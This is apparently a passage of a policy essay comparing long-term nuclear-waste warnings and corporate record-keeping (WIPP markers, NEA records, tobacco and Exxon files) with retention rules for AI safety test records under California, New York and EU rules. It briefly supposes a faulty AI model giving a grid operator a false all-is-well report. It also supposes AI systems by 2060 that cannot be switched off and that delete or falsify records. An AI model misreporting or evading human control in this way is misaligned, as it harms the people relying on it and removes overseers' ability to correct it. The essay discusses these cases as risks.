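The most detailed warning plans are for the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant (WIPP), a repository for waste from the American nuclear weapons program, in a salt formation about 657 meters below the ground in New Mexico. Before anyone designed a marker, four teams of experts imagined who might breach the repository and why, with possibilities ranging from drilling for oil or water to digging a deep tunnel between cities. *Ten Thousand Years of Solitude?*, by Benford, Kirkwood and colleagues, develops scenarios of this kind as a basis for designing warnings.

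Thirteen other experts, including linguists, astronomers, anthropologists and an artist, then formed two teams to design the markers. *Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (Trauth, Hora and Guzowski, 1993) describes their designs. Both teams wanted large banks of earth around the site, standing stones with inscriptions in several languages, small buried tablets for anyone who started to dig, and chambers containing detailed information. Both used a version of the four levels, although Team A added a fifth. They also repeated the message in many forms, so a reader who could not understand one might understand another.

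The teams disagreed about whether the site should frighten people. Team A wanted jagged earthworks that would make visitors uneasy before they read anything, along with carvings of faces showing horror and sickness. Van Luik and colleagues quote part of the message that the whole design should convey, "This place is not a place of honor". One contributor also wanted a memorial to the folly of the nuclear enterprise. Team B relied more on pictures and preferred a purely functional design. One of its members, a professional artist, thought that making the marker an artistic statement would confuse its basic message, though some colleagues on the panel wanted it to have as much aesthetic impact as possible.

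Team B also insisted that the messages be true. Its members thought that people had a right to know what their actions might do, and that readers who found one false statement might disbelieve the rest. They therefore wanted to mark only the ground above the waste, rather than all 16 square miles the government had reserved. Someone who drilled inside a much larger marked area and found nothing unusual might ignore the warning next time.

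Two of the four teams that had imagined the intruders recommended no marker, because a marker might attract curious visitors. This resembles Strauss-Kahn's case for forgetting. Team B rejected the recommendation because companies were already mining and drilling for oil in the area, so people would come anyway.

### How likely the warning is to get through

Both teams estimated the chance that their markers would survive, and the chance that someone who found surviving markers would interpret them correctly. Multiplying the two gives the chance that a message gets through. For people drilling for water, Team B's figures give the following results:

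| Technology of the society | After 500 years | After 2,000 years | After 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| More advanced than in the early 1990s | 81% | 77% | 84% |
| About the same | 81% | 68% | 48% |
| Less advanced | 72% | 49% | 12% |

The top row rises at the end because Team B was almost certain that an advanced society 10,000 years from now could interpret any markers it found. The bottom row is more worrying because a less advanced society could still drill but would have the most trouble interpreting the inscriptions.

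These figures are informed guesses, because nobody can run the experiment. Team A's members separately estimated the chance that the same drillers, in a less advanced society after 10,000 years, would understand a surviving marker, and their answers ranged from 1 percent to 50 percent. The experts agreed much more closely about the first few centuries. All six gave the markers at least a 90 percent chance of lasting 200 years, and gave drillers with technology like ours at least a 95 percent chance of understanding them at that point.

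Neither team estimated whether people who understood the warning would obey it. The study assumed that they would, and Team A considered its job done once the reader understood, because anyone who then dug would be doing so deliberately. This made sense under a rule about accidental intrusion, but if the aim is to prevent injuries, a warning that people understand and ignore has failed.

Regulators were cautious about relying on such estimates. The EPA's 1985 guidance let operators assume that markers would prevent some intrusions, but not all. In *Effectiveness of Passive Institutional Controls in Reducing Inadvertent Human Intrusion* (1996), Trauth, Guzowski and colleagues studied how far the safety calculations for WIPP could count on markers and records to reduce intrusions. An advisory committee agreed that such measures would probably help, but doubted that anyone could rigorously calculate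 how much. According to Van Luik and colleagues, the calculations assume no benefit from markers after the first 100 years and an average of eight intrusions over 10,000 years, and the repository still meets the limits.

### From monuments to records

The Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), part of the OECD group of mostly wealthy countries, began an initiative on records, knowledge and memory in 2011. NEA's *Radioactive Waste Management and Constructing Memory for Future Generations* (2015) reports that experts in the 1980s saw preserving information only as a way to keep people out of a repository site. The initiative also aimed for later generations to have the information they would need to make their own decisions about the site, and to keep watching over it for as long as practicable.

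The NEA distinguished three periods. The short term lasts until the repository closes, which may take about a century. The medium term covers the next few hundred years, when the site is closed but people still oversee it. The long term begins when that oversight ends. The NEA's review found that most earlier work had dealt with either the present or an indefinite long term, and had neglected the centuries in between.

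It also concluded that no single method could preserve the information for centuries or millennia, and recommended combining two kinds of transmission. In *mediated* transmission, each generation passes the information to the next, as when an archivist copies an old file and adds a translation. In *non-mediated* transmission, a message goes directly to a reader in the distant future, as when someone digs up an inscribed stone. Mediated transmission allows people to correct and update the message, but fails if a generation loses interest. Non-mediated transmission does not depend on the people in between, but nobody can explain the message if the reader does not understand it.

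A repository may produce well over 10,000 records, so the NEA proposed two selections from them. *Developing a Key Information File for a Radioactive Waste Repository* (2019) sets out the shorter one, and *Compiling a Set of Essential Records for a Radioactive Waste Repository* (2019) sets out the longer one.

| | Key Information File | Set of Essential Records |
|---|---|---|
| Length | About 40 pages | Several documents, probably hundreds of pages |
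| Readers | Educated people who are not specialists | Specialists, regulators and other decision-makers |
| Contents | The site's location and design, the waste and its dangers, the case for its safety, and where to find fuller records | Detailed technical information about the site, its contents and its safety |
| Who holds it | Many people and institutions, such as schools, libraries and local authorities | At least two institutions, the repository and the national archive |

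The Key Information File follows a standard format, so that someone who has seen one can recognize another. It gives the site's coordinates and depth, and lists similar repositories elsewhere. If every country includes such a list, a site whose own records have disappeared may still appear in dozens of foreign files. The introduction and the list of other sites should ideally be in several languages.

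The Set of Essential Records is harder to choose, because nobody knows what later specialists will want. The NEA started from what specialists need today and decided not to speculate about distant societies. Its example procedure assumes that later people may want to assess the site's safety for themselves, retrieve material from it, or trace past decisions. To trace those decisions, they would need to know why the builders chose this site, why they preferred one filling material to another, and why the authorities licensed a particular step. Somebody has to preserve these reasons, even though a driller would have no use for them.

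Keeping only the records the law requires may not be enough. A safety case, the argument that a repository is safe, may depend on research reports outside the official file, and an archive may refuse those reports for lack of space. Some records the law protects, such as construction contracts, may be useless once the site has closed. One Japanese safety case had a 70-page summary, a 450-page main report and about 3,200 pages of supporting documents, not counting the research behind them. Discarding most records therefore makes it easier to keep and copy the important ones, but someone has to be able to identify them.

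### France, Sweden and Finland

The NEA based the Key Information File partly on a summary that Andra, the French waste agency, was preparing for the Centre de la Manche, a surface repository. By 2019, draft files existed for that site, for a planned deep repository at Forsmark in Sweden, and for WIPP. Abe Van Luik, who wrote with colleagues about the ethics of these warnings, was the lead author of the WIPP draft.

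By then, Sweden and Finland had chosen a site and a method. Tondel and Lindahl (2019), in *Intergenerational Ethical Issues and Communication Related to High-Level Nuclear Waste Repositories*, explain that both countries planned to put spent fuel in copper canisters, surround these with clay, and bury them about 500 meters deep in bedrock. Sweden expected to bury about 6,000 canisters and close its repository in 2090, and Finland planned to seal its own in 2120. The builders expect the barriers to hold for 100,000 years.

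SKB, the Swedish waste company, had an action plan for preserving information that was concrete for only the next five years. Staff will be working at the site for decades and can revise the plan, so this is less of a problem than it seems next to 100,000 years. The risk may be greater after they leave. SKB will cease to exist once it has sealed the repository, and the Swedish state is already expected to take over. An AI developer may have no known successor to take responsibility for its records.

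Tondel and Lindahl object that the Set of Essential Records, as the NEA describes it, relies on paper documents in English and so gives little guidance for a period of several thousand years. The criticism is fair as far as the distant future is concerned, but the NEA expects the set to matter most in the first few centuries after closure. The International Council on Archives (2023) also proposes methods meant to serve both short-term and long-term needs for information about the waste.

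### How warnings fail

Records often disappear long before the language they are written in. The NEA warns that important ones can be lost within a few years or decades. A surviving file may lack context, or may not distinguish what the builders intended from what they built. The NEA therefore wants descriptions of a planned design to be labeled as plans and replaced with descriptions of the finished site as soon as possible. An AI developer could make the same mistake by keeping a model's safety plan but no record of the safeguards actually used.

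Over longer periods, the language of a warning becomes hard to understand. The EPA chapter quotes a line from *Sir Gawain and the Green Knight*, written about 1375: "The stele of a stif staff the sturne hit bi gripte". It means that a grim man gripped something by its strong handle, which few English speakers today would guess. By one estimate, only about 12 percent of basic English words will still exist in the year 12,000.

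People may also learn to read a warning too late. Archaeologists dug up many sites in Mesopotamia before scholars could read cuneiform, the local script. Most of the tablets were also underground, so nobody could have read them without digging. If a tablet had warned of a danger below, the digger would have found both together.

Other warnings fail even though people understand them. Tondel and Lindahl describe hundreds of stones along the coast of Japan that commemorate past tsunamis and warn of future ones. One at Aneyoshi warns against building homes below it. Another, raised in Osaka in 1855, bears a request to ink its letters from time to time so that the text stays legible, and modern Japanese readers can still understand it. But with some exceptions, people ignored the stones and built near the shore. Tondel and Lindahl attribute this partly to short memories and the rarity of large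 tsunamis. Later, higher waves also washed some of the stones away.

They also mention curses on Egyptian tombs and on a Swedish runestone, but these did not keep out tomb robbers or archaeologists, and the runestone may even have encouraged people to look for treasure. Curses are a poor test of whether warnings work, though, because the archaeologists were right not to believe threats such as punishment by crocodiles. The tsunami stones are better evidence because their warnings were true and readers could have acted on them.

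Even so, these cases do not show how often such warnings work. Failures are easier to see than successes, because a house that somebody decided not to build leaves no trace. But the cases are evidence against the 1993 study's assumption that people who understand a danger will avoid it. Someone who wants to live near the harbor, and whose parents lived there safely, has a reason to discount a warning stone. A grid operator who has used an AI model for twenty years without trouble might discount a developer's old warning for the same reason.

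### How much a warning is worth

Van Luik and colleagues think experts on markers have paid too little attention to cost. One early vision for WIPP included huge monuments, rooms full of records and inscriptions in seven languages. American taxpayers would pay for all of it, because the waste comes from government weapons programs. Van Luik and colleagues ask how much harm the markers would prevent, and to whom.

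Their answer is very little. The repository meets its safety limits even with eight intrusions. They do not expect a driller who breaks in to receive a consequential dose, and they point out that doctors can treat acute exposure and people can clean up contaminated ground. People alive today face larger risks that the same money could reduce. They also borrow the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's argument that later generations benefit from the progress of earlier ones, so impoverishing the present would harm the future too.

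This argument rests on the expected benefit of a warning, which is *p* × *H* × *w*, where *p* is the chance that a harm would otherwise occur, *H* is how bad it would be, and *w* is the chance that the warning prevents it. If *p* × *H* is tiny, even a perfect warning has little expected benefit. Making a monument last longer raises *w* but costs more, because the builders must start with extra stone and earth to allow for wear.

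The authors sent their paper to the astronomer Martin Rees, who has written about threats to human survival. He agreed that the warnings were "a low priority" and said the world could be unimaginably different in 10,000 years. He also found it incongruous that repositories must be safe for 10,000 years when policymakers can barely plan a few decades ahead on energy and climate.

The authors work for the American energy department, which owns WIPP, and for one of its contractors, so they have an interest in low estimates of the danger and the necessary spending. Shrader-Frechette would also question how anyone can be so confident about leaks thousands of years from now. When the authors discuss treatment, they assume that the victims have modern medicine and know they have been near radioactive waste. People who had lost all knowledge of the site might have neither advantage. The authors are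 therefore assuming that the victims already have some of the information a warning is supposed to provide.

Still, their main claim seems right. It would be hard to justify spending money to make a monument last a few thousand years longer if the same sum could prevent many serious injuries today, because the monument would reduce only a small risk, even though the possible victims are future generations.

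They still think the present generation should act, and they call a journalist's suggestion to leave the site unmarked, partly to save money, untenable. The law requires markers, and international advice strongly favors them. They also say that people have an ethical obligation to make a good-faith effort to inform the future about what lies below. By their own figures, the benefit of the warning is very small, so they seem to think that people who leave a danger behind owe some honest account of it even if the account will probably save nobody. This is close to the view that we owe future people information as such. It supports simple markers and good archives much better than it supports a field of granite monuments.

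### Whether AI is like buried waste

Buried waste has a fixed location, so a Key Information File can give its coordinates, and a marker can stand where a driller is likely to arrive. Copies and altered versions of an AI model may be running anywhere. The file for the faulty 2026 model would therefore need to list its descendants and the systems that use them, and somebody would have to keep updating the list long after the release. The developer could put a notice in the model's own files, but anyone who modified the model could leave it out.

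A warning about buried waste also requires less action from the reader. A driller can mostly protect herself by not digging, so "dangerous, do not dig" is nearly enough. But a fault in a model that already helps run a power grid does damage if everyone carries on as usual, so the operators have to stop using a system that seems to work and pay for another. In this respect, the tsunami stones are a closer parallel than the WIPP markers, and a less encouraging one.

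The message for an AI system is also more technical. "This model is dangerous" would be true of many useful models under some conditions, and it would not help an engineer decide what to do. She would need to know which inputs cause the fault, how often it appeared in tests, and whether a repair exists. These details belong to Kaplan's third and fourth levels, which no earthwork can convey. Team B's rule about truth also applies. If a developer describes every risk in the same alarming terms, operators who see nothing go wrong will stop reading the warnings, just as a driller who finds nothing inside a marked area will stop heeding the markers.

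It is also harder to know what to write about an AI model than about nuclear waste. Physicists can calculate how fast the radioactivity in a canister declines, so a Key Information File can describe the hazard at any later date. But an AI model may become more dangerous when someone uses it for a new purpose. A developer in 2026 cannot predict every use, but it can describe the conditions under which it tested the model, and a later engineer can compare them with her own.

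An AI developer's warning doesn't have to last as long as a repository's, which makes it easier to preserve and understand. If the harm comes in 2050, the warning's readers will speak today's languages and will very probably have access to archives, so the problems that led the WIPP designers to consider facial expressions and star charts hardly arise. The developer needs the kind of short summary, fuller record and reliable custodian that the NEA recommends for the first few centuries, but for a much shorter period. Even so, a record can disappear within a few years.

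An AI developer may also have less reason than a waste agency to preserve its records. The agency exists to deal with the danger, and in Sweden the nuclear companies must pay the full cost of disposal. An AI company's old tests may embarrass it, and there may be no money set aside to maintain them. The NEA's advice to plan while funding is still available therefore applies at least as strongly to AI companies.

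The remaining difference is the size of the harm. Van Luik and colleagues argue that a sealed repository, which they think poses almost no risk, cannot validly be compared to a threat to human existence. Rees had listed AI among possible threats of that kind in 2013. An AI developer might take Van Luik and colleagues' argument to mean that nothing about nuclear warnings applies to it.

If a good-faith effort to warn is due even when the risk is close to zero, it is hard to see why a developer would owe less for a larger risk of harm that leaves people alive. The proportionality argument then also supports spending more. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the faulty model will cause a blackout costing $1 billion, and that keeping and distributing a good warning costs $100,000. The warning would break even if it had a 1 percent chance of preventing the blackout, since 0.01 × $1 billion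 × 0.01 is $100,000. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the harm from any information that would help attackers. But storing a file for 25 years is so much cheaper than building a monument to last 10,000 that even an unreliable warning could be worth sending.

If the catastrophe would kill everyone, *H* is enormous, but this strengthens the case for a warning only if the warning can arrive in time. If nobody reads the message until afterwards, *w* is zero, so its product with *H* is zero too. The developer would do more good by spending the same money on preventing the catastrophe or on warning people who could still stop it.

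Relying on warnings is also riskier when the danger is large. A failed marker is tolerable at WIPP because its operators have to show that the repository would meet its limits even if people drilled into it eight times. An AI developer held to a similar standard would still have to write a warning, but it would also need to show that its model was acceptably safe even if nobody ever read it.

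## What a record is worth if the catastrophe happens, and if it does not

For a developer, keeping test files for later readers looks like a waste of money. If an AI catastrophe kills everyone, nobody will be left to open the files, and if nothing goes wrong, perhaps nobody will want to.

But most of the outcomes people worry about lie between those two extremes. An AI model may nearly cause a disaster, or cause one that most people survive, or leave people alive but unable to control the systems around them. A record has some use in each of these cases, and sometimes at the two extremes as well.

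### If nothing goes wrong

Suppose a developer estimates, before each of 100 releases, that the model has a 1 percent chance of causing a serious accident. If the estimates are right, about one of the models should cause an accident. If six do, the estimates were almost certainly too low, because accurate estimates would be followed by six or more accidents less than one time in a thousand (assuming the accidents are independent). But a later reader can work this out only if she has the estimates for the 94 models that caused no accident, because she can't learn from the accident files alone how many accidents the developer expected.

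This method fails for extinction, because anyone alive to count human extinctions will count none. At the 2 percent risk per release in Häggström's example, humanity has a slightly better than even chance of surviving thirty-four releases. The survivors, having seen no catastrophe, might conclude that the releases had been safe. They would have to study the tests, the near misses and the reasoning behind each release to find out how lucky they had been.

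Physicists left a record of such reasoning about the atomic bomb. Some had worried that an explosion might start a nuclear reaction that would set the whole atmosphere on fire. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Arthur Compton, a senior Manhattan Project physicist, who thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". In 1946, three of the project's scientists wrote up the calculations in a Los Alamos report known as LA-602.

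They calculated how much energy nitrogen nuclei in hot air would release by reacting with one another, and how much the air would lose as radiation. Where they were unsure of a quantity, they assumed the more dangerous value. The losses still exceeded the gains, so the reaction would die out. The margin became uncomfortably small at extreme temperatures, but no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to those temperatures. They also admitted that their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and recommended further work.

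The government has since declassified LA-602, so anyone can check the argument. Without such a report, we would know that the atmosphere did not catch fire, but not whether the physicists had good reason to expect that it wouldn't.

LA-602 dates from 1946, the year after the first bomb test in July 1945. Physicists had also done calculations before the test, but LA-602 does not record the decision to go ahead. It gives no probability that the calculations were wrong, and it does not show who judged the risk acceptable or whether anyone objected. A woman born in 2045 who wanted to know why a developer released a model would have the same difficulty if only a technical report written a year after the release survived.

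Another estimate from the period stayed secret much longer. Reines (1947), in *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere*, estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to pollute the atmosphere with radioactivity. People who took the report from the document room signed a form accepting full responsibility for storing it safely under existing regulations. The rules protected the report but also kept it secret, and reviewers did not clear it until 2024.

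### Near misses and accidents

After a near miss, a record can still help people prevent a disaster if they read it in time. It should explain what stopped the disaster as well as what nearly caused it, because the fact that nobody was hurt doesn't show whether a safeguard worked or the company was lucky. If an automatic monitor caught the model, other companies should probably install one. If an engineer happened to glance at the right screen, the company needs a better safeguard.

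If the faulty 2026 model does black out a hospital in 2050, engineers can use the test file to find other systems with the same fault. The injured can use it to show what the company knew and to claim compensation. It can also clear innocent people. If an inquiry blames a grid operator who took no action because the model showed no problem, the developer's old test results may be the best evidence that she was not at fault.

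The tobacco industry's files show how useful such evidence can be and how late it can arrive. On July 17, 1963, Addison Yeaman, chief lawyer of the cigarette company Brown & Williamson, wrote in an internal memo that the company was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". *Tobacco Under Oath*, from the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, presents his words alongside the testimony of tobacco executives who each told a congressional committee decades later that they believed nicotine was not addictive.

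According to Frontline's *Addison Yeaman Memo*, Merrell Williams stole the memo while working for a law firm that represented Brown & Williamson. In 1994 an anonymous sender using the name "Mr. Butts" sent a set of the company's papers to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The UCSF Library says that Glantz passed the papers on to it, and that the company sued to remove them and lost. Glantz recalls in *Tobacco documents* (2021) that the papers led to five articles in the medical journal *JAMA* in July 1995.

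Far more documents came out through the courts. Several American states had sued the industry to recover the cost of treating smokers, and had obtained millions of pages as evidence. Minnesota's attorney general broke precedent by insisting that his state's settlement make the files public. The 1998 settlements required the companies to open their files and make yearly payments to the states. The library opened a permanent archive in 2002, starting with about 40 million pages.

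Researchers learned from these files about the companies' motives as well as the dangers of cigarettes. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* describes a 1989 planning document, written for a major British tobacco company, which showed that the companies knew voluntary agreements on marketing and labeling did not work and promoted them partly to avoid binding rules. People could learn this only from a record of the companies' reasons, not from a health warning.

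Exxon's climate scientists left projections that later readers could check. Journalists discovered internal memos in 2015, and in 2023 Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes's *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* compared the company's projections with the warming that followed. Of the sixteen projections it found in memos and scientific papers from 1977 to 2003, ten were consistent with the observed warming. Some of the sixteen were alternative scenarios from the same graph, and counting each graph or table only once, ten out of twelve were consistent. On average the company's scientists had projected 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as academic and government scientists. Yet in 2000 the company's chief executive wrote that scientists did not understand the climate well enough to make reasonable predictions.

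Two of the three authors have given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies, so they are not neutral. But others can check their comparison, because Exxon's scientists wrote down their numbers and assumptions. Nobody could have scored the accuracy of a memo that only called global warming a serious concern.

The public learned little about the climate from Exxon's memos, because independent scientists were publishing similar projections. The memos mainly showed what Exxon knew, which matters for blame and compensation. An AI developer's files could matter more as a warning, because the developer may be the only one who tested the model before its release.

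| Record | Written | Who kept it | How outsiders got it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LA-602 | 1946 | A government laboratory, under secrecy rules | Declassification |
| Reines's estimate | 1947 | A government laboratory, under secrecy rules | Declassification in 2024 |
| Yeaman's memo | 1963 | The company and its lawyers | A leak in 1994 |
| Most other tobacco files | Over several decades | The companies | Lawsuits, mainly from 1998 |
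| Exxon's memos | 1977–1985 | The company | Journalists from 2015, and the company's own public archive |

Only the two government reports survived under official rules for keeping documents, and those rules were meant to protect secrets, not to inform later generations. The companies kept their files for their own purposes. Yeaman's memo stayed private for thirty-one years, so it did not help someone who started smoking in 1963 and died of it in 1990. The memo could easily have stayed private longer if Williams had worked somewhere else.

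### Loss of control and extinction

Suppose that by 2060 AI systems run the economy and the armed forces, and nobody can switch them off or change their aims. A woman born in 2045 could still read a developer's files, but she could not sue anyone or vote for a remedy. The files might help people predict what the systems will do, or find a weakness they could use to regain some control. But the systems could delete or falsify any copies they can reach, and repair any weakness the files describe. A paper copy in a vault might therefore be worth more than many copies online.

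If everyone dies, the record is worthless from then on, because even if some AI system read it, this would not help any human being. But the record could have made a difference before the catastrophe. Someone might have read it in time to prevent the release. Or the people who made the decision might have been more careful because they expected others to read about it one day, even if nobody ever opened the record.

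### Whether expecting scrutiny makes people careful

Later scrutiny could deter someone from risking extinction if people judge his decision by what he knew at the time, and not only by its result. If they judged only by results, it could not deter him, because nobody would be left to blame him if the gamble failed, and there would be no disaster to blame him for if it succeeded.

An executive can be punished for approving a release only if people survive it. Suppose the release has a chance *p* of killing everyone. If people survive, there is a chance *q* that reviewers will read the record and impose a penalty *L* on the executive. His expected penalty is (1 − *p*) × *q* × *L*. If *p* is 2 percent, *q* is 50 percent and *L* is $10 million, the expected penalty is $4.9 million. Without a record, *q* would be close to zero.

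Under the formula, the expected penalty falls as the release becomes more dangerous. At a 50 percent risk of extinction, it is only $2.5 million. Reviewers can correct for this by punishing worse gambles more severely, but they need the record to tell which gambles were worse.

In *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, John and MacAskill propose something similar for governments. They imagine a legislative chamber for future generations whose members' pensions would depend on how their decisions turned out decades later. In *Securing Political Accountability to Future Generations with Retrospective Accountability*, John develops the idea for an assembly of randomly chosen citizens. Independent archivists would record its decisions and deliberations, and thirty years later a second assembly would set its members' pension bonuses. A third assembly would judge the second after another thirty years,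 so the second assembly's members would have a reason to do a good job of judging their predecessors.

Such a chain can fail if everyone knows which assembly will be last and expects it to judge badly. The assembly before it then gains nothing by judging well, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier assembly, back to the first. John suggests either choosing final judges whom everyone trusts or leaving the chain without a known end. But someone who expects AI to kill everyone within thirty years also expects the chain to end, and so has little reason to care about their bonus. Later scrutiny may therefore have the least influence on the people who think the danger is closest.

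John leaves open whether later assemblies should judge by results or by the information available at the time, and sees advantages in both. Only judging by the information available at the time would work for extinction risks. He acknowledges that nobody has tried such a scheme and that we don't know whether people would respond to it as he assumes.

The people judged may also be dead by the time a record is opened. An executive who is sixty in 2026 would be ninety-seven when a file sealed until 2063 was opened. John suggests rewards that outlast people, such as continuing their projects or protecting their legacy, but he concedes that nobody knows how strongly these would motivate them. Companies can outlive their executives, and tobacco companies were still paying in 1998 for conduct going back decades. But a young AI company may not last that long. A confidential review five years after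 a release would probably deter its executives more than a public one after thirty-seven.

John and MacAskill also mention a penalty that does not depend on anyone surviving. Under it, legislators who propose a law with harmful long-term effects would pay an insurance premium to cover the expected damage. An AI developer that had to pay such a premium before each release would bear that cost even if the release then killed everyone. The developer's test results would help set the premium, although it is hard to see how an insurer could price extinction.

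The tobacco industry offers some discouraging evidence about how companies respond to the prospect of scrutiny. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry*, one of the *JAMA* articles, found a sophisticated legal and public relations strategy to avoid liability. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* cautions that its findings probably understate what the companies did, because the companies had a history of destroying documents. People do not usually destroy documents they think nobody will ever care about, so the companies seem to have taken later scrutiny seriously, but they responded by controlling the evidence instead of telling smokers the truth.

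Exxon's scientists set out their projections plainly in a 1982 briefing marked for authorized company use only, perhaps because they did not expect outsiders to read it. If so, telling people that strangers will examine their records could make those records less informative. To keep the records informative, a developer's staff would need to fear the consequences of destroying or falsifying a record more than the consequences of what it contained. Some of them would probably then take more care over their decisions, but there is little direct evidence of how much.

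### The right to know

United Nations principles already treat the destruction of some records as a wrong. Lackey (2022), in *Epistemic Reparations and the Right to Be Known*, draws on a 1997 UN report on human rights abusers who escape punishment. The report recognized a *right to know* what happened. This is an individual right of victims and their families, and also a collective right that a society needs to learn from history and prevent further abuses.

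*Updated Set of principles for the protection and promotion of human rights* (Orentlicher, 2005), prepared for the UN, sets out the matching duties of states. States must preserve archives and other evidence of violations, give victims access to them, and penalize anyone who removes, destroys or falsifies them. Victims have the right whether or not there is a court case, and it does not expire. The principles are guidelines, not a treaty.

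Lackey argues that victims also have a *right to be known*, meaning that other people should listen to them and take in what they say. One of her examples is Lewis Fogle, who served thirty-four years in prison for a murder before DNA testing helped to clear him. After his release, he still wanted people to know the truth about his case. The grid operator whom everyone wrongly blames for the blackout would have a similar complaint on a smaller scale, and people might not believe her without the developer's file. Lackey also thinks the wrongdoer need not be a state, and cites the gymnasts whom a team doctor abused, so her argument could cover victims of a company.

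It is less clear that a right to know covers risks that harmed nobody. Orentlicher's principles concern "heinous crimes" and other violations that have already happened, and the archives she has in mind come mainly from state bodies and official inquiries. A company's file on a fault that has not yet hurt anyone falls outside these principles. If the fault later causes a disaster, the company may already have deleted the file.

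The purpose of the collective right seems to extend to near misses. If a society needs to know about past atrocities to prevent new ones, it also needs to know about near misses, which can teach some of the same lessons before anyone dies. Exposing millions of people to a serious risk of death without asking them may also be a wrong even if they all survive, as Häggström's taxi passenger would insist.

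The individual right is harder to extend. Lackey values hearing victims for its own sake, not only as a way to prevent further wrongs, but after a near miss there may be no victim to hear. This inalienable right would also mean less to the families of people whom a government has killed if it covered the files on every product that carries some risk, as almost all do. It seems reasonable to extend the collective right to risks of mass death, but not to every fault in a model that writes advertisements. Even this would be a new principle rather than an application of existing ones.

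The case for a right to know is stronger if people permanently lose control to AI systems. Orentlicher describes a people's knowledge of the history of its oppression as part of its heritage. People who had lost control could reasonably want to know how it happened, even if knowing could no longer help them escape.

### Duties to history

An engineer might also have a reason to keep a record even if it never helps anyone. Smilansky (2020), in *The Idea of Moral Duties to History*, argues that history itself creates moral duties for individuals. He distinguishes this from the familiar idea that we should learn from the past to live better. Some of these duties are owed to good people who lived before us, but he thinks duties to history go beyond those.

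Suppose an employee risked her career in 2026 to stop a dangerous test, and the file is the only evidence that she did. By 2036 she has died, the fault no longer exists, and the company wants to delete the file. On a view like Smilansky's, a colleague might have a duty to save it simply because what she did should not disappear without trace. This would be a reason to keep the file, though not necessarily to publish it. It would apply more naturally to the colleague than to the company, since Smilansky is writing about individuals. If the catastrophe killed everyone, nobody would be left to have the duty.

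## What AI developers keep now and what later scrutiny would need

The law may require an AI developer to keep some of its files for a few years, whether or not the developer owes anything to future generations. As of late 2026, the main rules come from California, New York and the European Union. They all set minimum periods, so a developer may keep its files longer.

### What the law requires

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations (text in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report summarizing their assessments of those risks and the results. They may redact these documents to protect trade secrets,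 cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the redactions and keep the unredacted information for five years.

The act does not say when the five-year retention period starts, though the day of publication is the natural reading. The rule covers only what the developer removed from a document it had to publish. Because that document is largely a summary, a developer could keep the removed sentences and delete the records of the tests behind them.

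The act might not treat the fault in the 2026 model as a catastrophic risk. Its definition requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control. A model that gives a grid operator a false report that all is well has arguably done none of these things, even if the blackout kills hundreds of people.

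Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and large developers must also send it regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models in-house. Both kinds of report are exempt from the state's public records law, and the exemption has no end date. From 2027 the office will publish an annual account of incidents, but only in anonymized, aggregated form. A voter in 2063 might learn roughly how many incidents developers reported in a given year, but not which companies had them.

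New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the final amendments in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the act sets the same five-year period for keeping unredacted information as California does.

An earlier version would have required developers to keep unredacted safety protocols for as long as they deployed the model, plus five years, according to the National Law Review. LegiPlex reports a similar rule in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. If a company offered a model for twenty years, those rules would have required it to keep the protocol for twenty-five years instead of five.

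The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (general-purpose AI) (2025) sets the longest retention period. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to keep detailed descriptions of a model's design, evaluations and safety measures for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. They must keep documents about serious incidents for at least five years from the incident or the date of the document, whichever is later.

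The ten years run from the start of sales, so a developer that sold a model for eight years would have to keep the evaluations for only two years after withdrawing it. For a model that a company uses only in-house, the period may never start.

Signatories also agree to keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessments, but the Code does not say for how long. They need not compile the information until the AI Office, the European regulator, asks for it. The reasons for decisions therefore have the weakest protection, although they are the hardest part of the record to reconstruct. Near misses have little more protection. A report on a serious incident should mention any related pattern of near misses, but a company that fixed a dangerous fault before it hurt anyone would have no serious incident to report.

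The Code is voluntary, though developers that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft among the signatories, but not Meta. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains these rules on records.

Suppose a developer releases a model in California, New York and Europe in November 2026, and a girl is born the same day.

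| Rule | What the developer must keep | When the period ends | Her age then |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Unredacted versions of documents published at release | November 2031, counting from publication | 5 |
| RAISE Act | Unredacted versions of documents published from January 2027 | January 2032 at the earliest | 5 |
| EU Code, incidents | Documents about a serious incident in November 2030 | November 2035, or later for later documents | 9 |
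| EU Code, evaluations | Detailed descriptions of tests, results and safety measures | November 2036 | 10 |

The last of these retention periods ends in 2036, eight years before she can vote. For the woman born in 2045 to read the evaluations at eighteen, they would have to survive for thirty-seven years. A company that deleted its test file in December 2036 would break none of these rules. If a later model derived from this one caused a blackout at a hospital in 2050, and the Code still applied, the company would have to investigate the root cause fourteen years after it was allowed to delete the tests.

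Even the short retention periods may be hard to enforce. According to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*, California can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that fails to publish a document, report an incident or follow its own framework. That list does not include destroying a redacted passage early. New York's act gives private citizens no right to sue.

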